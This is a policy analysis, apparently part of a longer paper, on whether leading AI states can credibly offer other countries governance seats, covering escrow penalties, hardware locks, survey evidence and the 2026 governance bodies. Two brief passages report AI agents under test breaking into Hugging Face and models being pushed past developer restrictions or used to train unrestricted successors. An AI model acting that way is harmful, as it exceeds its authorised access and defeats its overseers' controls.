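| 40 | 40 | 0 | 6 | Respects it | 9 |
| 40 | Overriding is impossible | – | 6 | Respects it | 9 |

With a penalty of 14, the opportunist now offers the veto and overrides it. Because the recipient cannot distinguish the opportunist from a sincere leader, it values the veto at 3.6 and refuses to give up something worth 5 in return. The opportunist would prefer to respect the veto only if the penalty exceeded 34, the difference between 40 and 6.

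Patell and Guest find one case in which tied hands separate the types. An aggressive state might be so worried about rivals catching up that it would rather fight immediately than hold an advantage it could not use. The equivalent for seats is an opportunist that would find a respected veto worse than no agreement, perhaps because the delays would reduce its payoff by 12 and the recipient's restraint would add only 10. If overriding the veto would also leave it worse off, it would make no offer, so only a sincere leader would offer the veto. The opportunist in the original example was implicitly of this kind.

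A large enough penalty is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Other states can normally retaliate in later dealings, but a dominant enough country might not care.

The prospects are somewhat better for seats. The recipients may be allies whose cooperation the leader still wants, and the leader would usually gain less by ignoring a council's decision than by subjugating a rival. The rule for the size of the penalty still applies, but a large enough penalty may be feasible. Recipients should compare the penalty with what the leader could gain when the decision arises, which may be much more than it could gain at signing.

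A domestic law could make a promise somewhat harder to break. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over decisions to use force, but warn that the wording matters. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Similarly, a law that gave foreign governments a say over "commercial training runs" could fail to cover models the government trained itself.

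### Deposits and automatic penalties

A leader could hand over the penalty in advance rather than rely on voters or allies to punish it for breaking a commitment. In an escrow, an independent third party holds an asset and returns it only if the owner meets agreed conditions. Patell and Guest propose that the United States put money, computing resources or other assets into escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its commitment.

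This is a reducible cost, like the bank deposit in the previous section. In the model, a deposit makes both types comply if it is at least as large as the aggressive type's gain from breaking the promise. The earlier deposit of 12 would therefore fail once the aggressive type gained 34 by ignoring the veto.

If the bank returned the deposit after ten years, an opportunist could behave well until then and break the promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest returning the deposit long after AI reaches a specified capability, to give other states time to catch up or negotiate a new arrangement. Alternatively, the leader could deposit something that it can keep using but the holder can seize, such as AI chips in a foreign data center.

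The right size for the deposit is also hard to set, because AI could make the leader much richer. A deposit worth 5 percent of its annual output would be worth only 0.5 percent if output grew tenfold. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that economic growth does not make more plentiful, such as the prized historical artifacts that Patell and Guest mention.

A dominant state might also steal the deposit back. The bank could destroy it on learning of a breach, so the leader would have to act against the bank and the leader's victim at the same time. This danger seems smaller for a governance seat, since a leader that ignored a council in peacetime would also have to rob or attack the bank. But the bank might have more trouble recognizing a breach, because a secret training run, unlike a war, might leave little visible evidence.

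The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made a penalty nearly automatic. Any participant could report a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A seat agreement could use the same default. After a reported breach, the leader would lose its deposit unless the council's members voted to excuse the breach, so it could not escape the penalty simply by delaying a vote. But the leader could also lose its deposit over a false report, and Patell and Guest point out that any procedure for canceling the penalty gives a powerful state something to manipulate.

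### When the government changes

Even a perfectly informative signal can go out of date. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift problem". New officials may have different aims, and the same officials may become more aggressive once they have more power. Appointing people with a record of restraint gives other states some evidence about the present government, but a later president can replace those appointees.

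Their appendix calculates how much of this risk an adversary would tolerate. Let p be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive, c the harm the adversary would suffer from war, and V the harm it would suffer if the United States exploited its advantage. The expected harm from waiting is pV, so the adversary waits only if p is at most c/V. If c is 20 and V is 100, it would tolerate a probability of up to 20 percent.

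A recipient that is certain today's leader is sincere can accept the veto as long as the probability of an opportunist taking over before the important decisions is below 4/9, or about 44 percent. Above that, the voice is worth less than 5 on average. A recipient that thinks the leader is 70 percent likely to be sincere now can accept only about a 21 percent chance that a sincere leader is replaced by an opportunist, because the two risks compound.

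These limits apply only if the new government would break the promise despite the penalty. A penalty of 40 would stop a new government that stood to gain 34, just as it would have stopped the old one, although the appendix presents the change of type as a threat to tied hands in general. The danger comes from a successor that stands to gain more, or cares less about the penalty, than anyone expected at signing. The parties should therefore set the penalty high enough to deter the most tempted government likely to take office, even if everyone trusts the present one.

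### Removing the option

A leader could still break its promise if the gain outweighed the penalty. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the forbidden act extremely difficult or impossible. For example, developers could build AI systems that lacked the capabilities needed for conquest, or that refused to use them no matter what their operators asked. The military could build weapons that physically could not fire until an enemy had attacked.

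Commitments that rely on restricting what AI systems will do are mostly hypothetical for now. Users already get AI models to do things that developers tried to prevent. An adversary would have to verify the restrictions on every system it knew about and be satisfied that there were no others. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that helped someone else design them, or help train a successor without the restriction.

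A veto over training would need to prevent much less. Patell and Guest observe that a weapon limited to certain locations only has to detect where it is, while one limited to self-defense has to determine who attacked whom. A lock on large training runs would be closer to the location limit, because it would need to check a run's size and whether the council had approved it. Secret data centers would remain a problem. The section on the design of a veto examines the hardware.

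If such a lock worked, the veto would be worth 9 to the recipient whoever governed. An opportunist might also offer it, since it would keep 6 of its gain, but the recipient would not need to find out whether the leader was an opportunist. The lock also would not weaken if the gain from overriding the veto rose from 40 to 400.

But a lock would also bind a sincere leader in an emergency. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a cyberattack that only a newly trained model could stop, and obeying a veto then would cost the leader a further 80. The expected cost of granting an unbreakable veto would rise from 4 to 12. That is more than the 10 the leader gains, so the leader would not offer one. If overriding the veto carried a penalty of 40, the leader could override it in the emergency. Its expected cost would then be 8, so it could still make the offer. The recipient would accept, because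 a veto worth 9 that held 90 percent of the time would have an expected value of 8.1.

An opportunist would gain nothing by inventing an emergency, because the penalty of 40 would cancel the gain of 40. If the gain later rose to 60, the opportunist would have a reason to override the veto despite the penalty, whereas the lock would still prevent the override. Martin mentions a similar dilemma in the design of institutions. Drawing on Downs and Rocke, she notes that states may deliberately leave enforcement imperfect, because a member facing heavy punishment in a bad year might leave altogether.

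## Whether states discount cheap offers: the evidence

Premise 4 is a prediction that real governments discount cheap seats and give up little or nothing for them. The recipients in the worked examples calculated perfectly, but real governments may not. Officials might believe a cheap offer as readily as an expensive one, or they might disbelieve it and accept anyway.

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give people short scenarios that differ in one or two details and compare their answers. The scenarios mostly involve threats of war or promises of restraint, and the participants are mostly ordinary Americans. None of the experiments described here tests an offer of a seat on an AI governance body, so they bear on the premise only by analogy.

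### How much a threat has to cost

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They all read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one kind of cost and one of three amounts: 0 (costless), 2, or 10 (extremely costly). In the sunk-cost version, for example, X had incurred a cost it could not recover. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings.

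| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0 for every kind of cost except installments, where the difference could easily be chance. A cost of 2 helped only when it was reducible. For the other three kinds, the average was slightly lower at 2 than at 0, though these differences could also be chance. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to send a bigger one.

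The small reducible cost may have helped mainly because the costless version scored so low, so the result may be weaker evidence than it seems that a leader could win trust with a small deposit. X paid nothing in any of the costless versions, yet their averages ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone made a large difference. The costless version for reducible costs stated that X had paid 0 and would get back 0, which may have made the threat sound especially empty. A reducible cost of 2 scored 4.04, below the 4.45 for tied hands with no cost.

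These results partly support the premise that states discount cheap offers. If recipients of governance seats react as Quek's participants did, a leading state that spends a little on staff and meetings will be no more convincing than one that spends nothing. But in the sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of participants who read a costless threat still found it credible.

The sunk-cost result should also worry recipients, because it suggests that an opportunist might gain some credibility by wasting enough money. Raising the sunk cost from 0 to 10 increased the average rating by 0.85, compared with 0.46 for tied hands. But in the earlier example, an empty headquarters revealed nothing because an opportunist would have paid for it too. Participants were not necessarily wrong to raise their ratings, since Quek did not tell them what a bluffing X stood to gain.

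### Receivers who miss a signal or do not need one

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found a gap between how senders use costly signals and how receivers interpret them. Participants played games with real incentives, online and in a laboratory. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid.

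The cost was 2 on the same scale from 0 to 10. Quek notes that the game had a unique separating equilibrium, so a receiver who worked through the game should have learned a great deal from the payment. Still, 51 percent of receivers who got a costless threat in the Internet version gave way, as did 56 percent in the laboratory.

If governments behave like this, a sincere leader could give up enough to prove its sincerity and gain no credibility from it, while an opportunist could be believed without giving up anything. The later survey suggests that receivers might have responded to a much larger sacrifice. But the sacrifice needed to get people's attention may differ from the one needed to stop an opportunist from imitating a sincere leader.

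Receivers seem better at recognizing tied-hands signals. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about a fictional country that objected to an American military base in a neighboring state. In one version, the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in the other, the leader made no threat. Participants estimated whether the country's people would approve of how their leader handled the situation.

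The empty threat reduced the share who expected approval by 28.6 percentage points overall, 27.1 when the country was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship. The difference between the two could be due to chance. Recipients might therefore expect a Chinese leader to suffer politically for breaking a public commitment, as an American president would. But the experiment tested abandoned threats, and voters may care less about broken promises to foreigners.

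Words alone also had a large effect. Before participants learned how the dispute ended, the threat raised the share who expected an attack by 21.8 percentage points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship, compared with no threat. Participants may have believed the leader because backing down would be unpopular, or they may have taken the threat at face value. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people ignore statements that require no sacrifice to make.

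### Promises are harder to believe

Evidence about threats is an imperfect guide to offers of governance seats, because people seem to believe hostile signals more easily than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that participants took the mobilization of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not take the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. If recipients of seats share this bias, they may discount even offers that require a large sacrifice, and a leading state would have to give up far more to reassure them than Quek's results suggest.

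The survey in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* resembles the bargain over seats more closely, because participants had to decide whether to give something up in return for a promise of restraint. In March 2018, 1,028 Americans played a policy adviser in a future crisis. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to take action if the United States refused and said it looked forward to peaceful relations.

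The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then judged whether China would later challenge American forces in the region even if it got what it wanted.

A record of restraint raised belief in China's assurance by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, while military superiority lowered it by 0.18. The record also made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. This supports the step in premise 4 from disbelief to refusal, since participants conceded more readily when they expected China to make no further demands. But the record accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in how participants judged the assurance, and the experiment did not vary how much China gave up by making the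 promise.

Military superiority also made the threat more believable, so participants were more willing to concede even though they trusted China's assurance less. A recipient might likewise accept a seat it considers nearly worthless because it fears what the leading state would do if it refused. An observer who saw only the acceptance could easily mistake it for trust.

In this design, pressing Vietnam for more both broke an agreement and was aggressive, so participants could have been reacting to either. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the two in a survey of 1,515 American adults in May 2024. All of them read that China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup. Only half also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

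This information lowered average belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of respondents who thought they would believe those commitments fell by 18 percentage points. Average belief in Japan's commitments fell less, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share who thought they would believe them fell by 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

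American allies might be similarly forgiving if the United States overrode their votes on an AI council. Their forgiveness would weaken one of the penalties that could hold the leader to its promise. States that already distrust the leader would react more strongly, but they are less likely to accept its offer.

Even the loss of belief may have limited consequences, because Takei found no significant drop in participants' willingness to work with either government. The experiment also shows only that breaking a commitment damages a state's reputation. As Takei acknowledges, it does not show whether the prospect of that damage makes people believe a commitment when a state first offers it.

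### What decision-makers believe

Officials might reason differently from survey participants. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* cites research suggesting that elites are more patient and better at anticipating what others will do. This might make them more alert to a promise that the leader will later have a reason to break.

The best direct evidence supports the surveys. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran an experiment with decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs influenced how the politicians and the public judged a state's resolve. But politicians varied a great deal in how credible they found the signals. Their general attitudes to foreign policy explained this variation, whereas their military and political experience did not.

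The same offer from a leading state could therefore persuade one foreign minister but not another. Takei and colleagues also cite Yarhi-Milo's earlier finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. This is consistent with the simple model, in which a recipient that starts with enough trust accepts a seat even if offering it requires little sacrifice. The model fits less well if officials keep the same opinion of a leading state after it makes an offer that no opportunist would make. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on reassurance from adversaries, argues that costly signaling theory cannot explain why policymakers believe some signals and not others.

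States have sometimes believed a stronger state's promises and sometimes doubted them. Iraq's foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained that his country had no guarantee against another American attack, however fully it complied with weapons inspections. Before dismantling Libya's early-stage nuclear program in 2003, Muammar al-Gadhafi repeatedly sought and received American assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. He gave up the program partly in exchange for that promise, although he was also under American pressure. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government, arguably breaking its word. West Germany's acceptance of a consultative role in NATO's nuclear planning, discussed in the section on nuclear precedents, is a closer parallel to a governance seat.

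Cheap actions have sometimes impressed an adversary too. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. According to Quek, this was among the key reports Khrushchev received just before he decided to propose a peaceful settlement. But he also learned that American forces were on high alert and that an attack on Cuba might be imminent, so nobody can say how much the hospital report mattered.

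Alliances may also provide evidence. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser 2014) studies tied hands and sunk costs in extended nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear power promises to defend its allies. Quek counts it among the mixed evidence on whether costly signals are effective. It is indirect evidence about seats, because deterrence depends on a potential attacker believing the promise, whereas a seat has to convince the state that holds it.

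Historical records also leave out many of the cases that matter. Takei and colleagues point out that a state facing a very credible threat may concede before there is a crisis for historians to study. Likewise, the leading AI states most likely to have an offer of seats refused may never make one.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of premise 4 would have officials judge offers that differ only in how much the giver gives up. The officials should work on foreign or technology policy in countries that might receive such an offer, like India or the Netherlands. They would all read that the United States wanted their country to stop frontier training for ten years.

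One group would be offered nothing in return. The others would be offered the same seat on an AI council, with the same promise that the United States would postpone any deployment most members opposed. For these groups, the cost to the United States would vary:

- Nothing
- A small sum already spent on setting up the council
- A very large sum already spent on setting up the council
- A deposit of the same large sum, which the United States would lose if it broke the promise

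None of the money could go to the recipient or increase American computing power, because officials might then be responding to those benefits. Military signals raise the same problem. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, describe a disagreement over whether mobilizations work because backing down would be embarrassing or because they shift the balance of power.

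Officials would estimate how likely the United States was to keep its promise and how much money they would want on top of the seat before recommending acceptance. The second estimate matters because a seat can be useful even to a recipient that doubts the leader's sincerity. If officials demanded as much money with the free seat as with no seat, they would be treating it as worthless, as the strongest version of premise 4 predicts. If they demanded much less, they would be making a real concession in return for the free seat.

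Comparing the effects of the large sum and the deposit would distinguish two versions of the argument. If officials judge commitment by expense alone, both should reduce the amount they demand. If they reason as described in the section on costly signals, the deposit should reduce it much more, because only the deposit gives an opportunist a reason to keep its word.

Finding enough officials would be difficult. Takei calculated that an experiment needs about 392 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The number needed falls with the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect of 0.5 would require about 63 per group, or 315 officials across all five groups. Researchers could recruit fewer officials by showing each one several offers, but the officials might then notice that only the cost had changed and guess the experiment's purpose.

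Before showing officials the offer, the researchers should also ask how much they trust the United States. In theory, officials who already trust it enough should recommend accepting the seat even without a deposit, and only the more suspicious ones should need the deposit to recommend accepting.

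## Seats that inform or advise, and what they cost the leader

An official weighing such an offer would also want to know what powers the seat would give the country. The council in the proposed experiment could postpone a deployment, but the seats that leading states have actually offered in AI bodies mostly let their holders hear news, comment on plans or help write tests.

### Four weaker forms of voice

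At a minimum, a leader can inform another state about a decision, such as by sharing the result of a safety test or the date of a release. The value of this information depends heavily on timing. If a government learns two weeks before a release that a model is very good at finding software flaws, it can repair its hospitals' computers first, but learning the day after may be too late. The leader gives up some secrecy and risks the recipient leaking the news or exploiting the same flaws in someone else's computers.

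A leader that consults asks for other states' views before it decides. It has to send them a draft and wait for an answer, so it loses some time as well as secrecy. It can also go through these steps after privately making its decision. Recipients can make that a little harder by insisting on seeing drafts while several options are still open and on getting a written answer to each objection, though the leader can answer the objections and still do what it had planned.

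A state can also contribute tests or standards. If American developers check whether their models can help break into banks, Indonesia could add a test using the payment software its banks run. A developer whose model failed would learn of a danger it would otherwise have missed, and might fix it without anyone having to object. Definitions matter in the same way, because if governments agreed to report an AI "incident" only when it damaged American or Chinese targets, an attack on a bank in Jakarta would trigger no warning.

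Finally, a state or an expert body can advise in public. Voters, legislators and other governments then know that the leader received a warning, and some of them may punish it for ignoring the warning. But a confidential test that finds a serious flaw may lead the leader to change a release when many public statements would not.

### A measure of constraint

Staff, meetings and lost secrecy are the running costs of a seat. To see how much the seat restricts the leader, multiply three things:

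constraint = chance of disagreement × chance that an objection stops the act × leader's loss from not acting

Suppose the leader and the seat holder disagree about 2 decisions in 10, and the leader loses 50 whenever it drops something it wanted to do. An advisory seat that stops 5 percent of disputed acts costs the leader 0.2 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.5 per decision on average. A veto that stops 90 percent of them costs 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9. (The veto stops fewer than 100 percent because the leader might sometimes override or evade it.)

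The measure is a product of three numbers, so a seat does not constrain the leader at all if any of them is zero. Even a perfect veto restrains the leader little or not at all if it covers only decisions on which both states always agree, or decisions the leader hardly cares about.

The simple multiplication also assumes that the leader gives way as readily on important matters as on minor ones, which seems unlikely. Suppose one of the two disputed decisions is worth 95 to the leader and the other 5, so the average is still 50. If the leader takes the advice only on the smaller one, it has accepted half of all objections, and the formula gives a constraint of 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5 per decision. But the leader gave up only 5 over all ten decisions, or 0.5 each. A recipient should judge the seat by how much the leader gave up when it listened, because judging by how often it listened would overestimate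 the constraint tenfold in this example.

Counting disputes can also make a council look weaker than it is. A developer that expects an objection may drop a training run before proposing it, which leaves no dispute to count. A council that has never objected might be powerless, or it might be so powerful that nobody brings it a plan it would dislike.

The measure does not show how much the recipient benefits. If the leader would lose 50 by dropping an act, that act might threaten the recipient with a loss of 500 or of 5.

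### The arrangements of late 2026

Five arrangements come closest to giving states a place in decisions about AI, although one of them has room for only two.

| Arrangement | Who sits | What it can decide | What a leader gives up | What it asks of other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Individual experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | The content of the panel's reports; nothing binding in the Dialogue | Some time and attention | Nothing |
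| World AI Cooperation Organization (China) | 38 founding members | Joint projects and training | Hosting costs and any technology it shares | Membership and cooperation |
| Pax Silica (United States) | The United States and partners, including the European Union and India | Cooperation on supply chains | Some freedom in choosing suppliers, perhaps | Help in securing supply chains |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Government testing bodies, including the American one | Shared methods for testing models | Staff time and some technical knowledge | Joint technical work |
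| US–China "Super Intelligence" dialogue | The United States and China | What the two tell each other | Some secrecy toward its main rival | Nothing, because they have no seat |

The UN General Assembly (2025) established the panel and the Dialogue in a resolution of 26 August 2025. Both cover only non-military AI, as an earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), states. This excludes military decisions, on which a leading state may least want foreign opinions. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, so no government has a seat on it. Any UN member can take part in the Dialogue.

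The panel has been active, though neither it nor the Dialogue can delay the release of an AI model. In its July summary of the panel's preliminary report (2026), the United Nations promises an assessment of the evidence that favors neither optimism nor pessimism. In September the panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share models, and the panel said the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*.

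The panel's findings could not serve as a reward for restraint, because everyone can read them, including a state that has refused to give anything up.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body. In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an independent organization, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and global governance on AI. Representatives of 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, and the organization had 38 founding members by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). None of the first 29 countries belongs to the G7 or the European Union.

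The Russian site Klerk.ru (2026) lists WAICO's planned work as exchanges of experience and technology, coordination of national strategies, joint research and education, and the introduction of AI into industry and medicine. None of this would let Laos or Pakistan delay a Chinese training run. China has even invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which cites the South China Morning Post. China would be unlikely to invite its main rival into a body that it expected to interfere with Chinese models.

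At least one WAICO member, Iran, seems to want resources more than control. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If China provided this access, Iran would benefit without gaining any say over what China builds.

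China was the first member to ratify the agreement, and a foreign ministry spokesman said this showed its sincerity and firm commitment, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). Ratification is weak evidence of either, because the organization brings its host prestige and contacts with foreign governments whatever the host intends. A host that planned to ignore the other members would therefore ratify just as quickly as one that planned to listen.

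Pax Silica is the American counterpart to WAICO in that each gathers partners around a leading state. The United States started it at the end of 2025 to secure the supply chains AI depends on, and the European Commission has since signed on behalf of the European Union, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. The same article reports that China also invited the Commission to join WAICO. India has joined Pax Silica but not WAICO, The Tribune notes.

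Of the five, Pax Silica asks the most of its members, and some of them have a lot to offer. But cooperation over supplies concerns what American companies can buy, and an American company that already has enough chips in its data center needs nobody's approval to start a training run. A partner that objected to a model could threaten to withhold supplies, but its leverage would come from its factories or minerals, with or without a seat.

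Government institutes that test AI models are the best example of states contributing tests. The United States hosted the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, the other leading state, was not among them. Members can compare methods and run tests together. If a foreign institute finds a dangerous capability before release, the American developer may well fix it, but membership does not oblige the developer to hand over the model or wait for the result.

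The US–China dialogue might matter most to the leading states themselves, since they could use it to avoid a war over a misunderstanding. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the dialogue would meet by November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that the two countries had established the dialogue. He expected them to warn each other promptly of serious incidents and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

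These plans are still vague. The Tribune compares the warning channel with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, and notes that both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. According to Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included this. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), judged that the leaders had agreed on nothing significant at their November summit in Shenzhen.

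Other countries have no seat in the dialogue. A column in The Jakarta Post complained that Southeast Asia has none even though it is about to run American and Chinese systems in its banks, public administration and critical infrastructure. The region might still benefit from a warning that prevented a crisis between the two powers, but the warning would go to Beijing or Washington, which could decide whether to pass it on.

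### Why these seats are a poor test of the bargain

No leading state offered any of these seats as compensation for giving up frontier AI development. The UN bodies are open to states that have given up nothing. WAICO recruits members for cooperation, Pax Silica recruits them for supply chains, and the institutes do technical work. The US–China dialogue offers nothing to third states.

These examples therefore do not show that a leader would never offer more. The United States has no reason to give Indonesia something in return for a concession it has not asked Indonesia to make. A government that badly wanted another country to stop a frontier program might offer much more than an invitation to a conference.

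The existing bodies support the second premise of the argument against seats that barely constrain leaders, which is that leaders will grant such seats whatever their intentions. On the measure above, all five bodies impose almost no constraint. The leaders lose some staff time and secrecy, and gain information, partners or prestige in return.

Existing seats that inform or advise also lower the value of similar seats in a future bargain. If a country can already read the UN panel's reports, attend the Dialogue and exchange test methods through its institute, a new council that offered only those things would add nothing. The country would be giving up frontier development in return for what it already has. A leader that wants to offer a seat in exchange for that sacrifice has to include something states can't get without it.

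### What other states asked for, and the American answer

Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Many governments seem to agree. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a joint appeal at the United Nations, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

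The Call for Control asks companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to do their job. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

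The signatories did not ask for a veto. Convening states is a way to consult them, and sharing incident reports is a way to inform them. Verification would be the biggest change from current practice. A leader that volunteers information can omit or exaggerate things to suit itself, as in the earlier example of a sender who gains when others hold back. Inspectors with their own access to data centers or test results would make that harder. They would not stop a training run, but states would at least know about it.

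None of the Call's signatories promised to stay out of frontier AI in exchange for the new institution, though they asked that oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave a reason for signing that was unrelated to compensation. He said that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

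Kazakhstan signed the Call two months after becoming a founding member of WAICO. This suggests that its seat in Shanghai did not give it everything it wanted, although a government might just join whatever is open to it.

Neither leading state signed, and neither did Britain, France, India, Japan or South Korea. Around the same time, President Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any centralized international control of AI at the UN Security Council, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Trump instead announced an accord in which American AI companies voluntarily promised internal monitoring, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. VOA reports that in November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". China supports a central role for the UN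 in AI governance, but The Tribune's columnist thinks China is making no concessions on its AI capability.

The American refusal complicates the claim that weak seats cost a leader nothing. If an institution that only verifies and convenes cost nothing, the United States could have endorsed exploring one and gained some goodwill. Officials may fear that inspectors would see commercial or military secrets, or that a weak body would acquire stronger powers later. Some may object on principle to any international authority over American companies. Whatever the reason, the administration seems to expect a cost that the formula does not include.

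Recipients would learn very little if a government that likes international bodies offered them a seat in such an institution. If the offer came from a government that had publicly rejected such bodies, it would be surprising, and recipients could reasonably infer that the government's attitude had changed. They would still not know whether it intended to respect their objections, because an administration might reverse its position because it wanted a rival to stop, and plan to ignore the institution afterwards.

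### What a cheap seat can be worth

Defenders of weak seats can accept almost everything said so far about constraint. They reply that recipients also care about how well they can protect themselves, and that a leader can help with this while giving up little.

The recipient in the earlier example would lose 5 by stopping its program and valued an advisory seat at 3.6. The leader now adds two weeks' notice of every major release. If there is a 10 percent chance of a release that would do serious damage, and the notice would reduce the damage by 20, the notice is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 and raises the seat's value to 5.6. The recipient then accepts, even though it still puts the probability that the leader is sincere at only 0.4. If the leader loses another 0.5 from reduced secrecy, it gives up 1.5 in total for something it values at 10.

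This result assumes that even an opportunist would send the notice, which is plausible when a disaster abroad would embarrass its companies or spread to its own territory. It also assumes that the recipient would not get the notice otherwise. If the leader would warn everybody anyway, the recipient gets the 2 whether it stops or not, so the seat adds only 3.6 and the recipient should refuse. Information is more reliable when the leader has stronger reasons of its own to share it, but the recipient should also give up less to get it.

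Recipients also need to be able to use what they learn. The Jakarta Post's columnist describes Southeast Asia's capacity to evaluate advanced models as very uneven. A ministry with twenty specialists could do a lot with early access to a model, while one with none might be unable to use it. A leader could make the same seat more valuable to the weaker ministry by training its staff.

Early access to drafts is similar. The Tribune's column urges India to help shape the meanings of "incident" and "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle them and present them to everyone else. One good argument may be enough to change a definition in a draft, since nobody has yet built procedures around it, but changing it five years later means persuading every government that uses it. The Indian Express piece recommends that India seek a seat in any incident-reporting system, because harms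 that begin elsewhere will reach Indian markets.

A body without authority can also influence how people use AI, and The Business Times' *Waico* argues that China's organization could do so around the world. If officials in thirty countries took WAICO's courses on procuring and testing AI, many might adopt its methods simply because they knew them. That would increase the influence of whoever wrote the courses, so the recipient of a seat would need to help write them to benefit.

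The history of rules for cyberspace gives some idea of what consultation can achieve. According to the Indian Express column, a UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and spent a decade establishing that international law applies to cyberspace. In 2015 the group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking other countries' critical infrastructure. The next round of talks broke down over self-defense and the laws of war, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival processes, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. A permanent body has since taken over, but its conclusions are still not binding.

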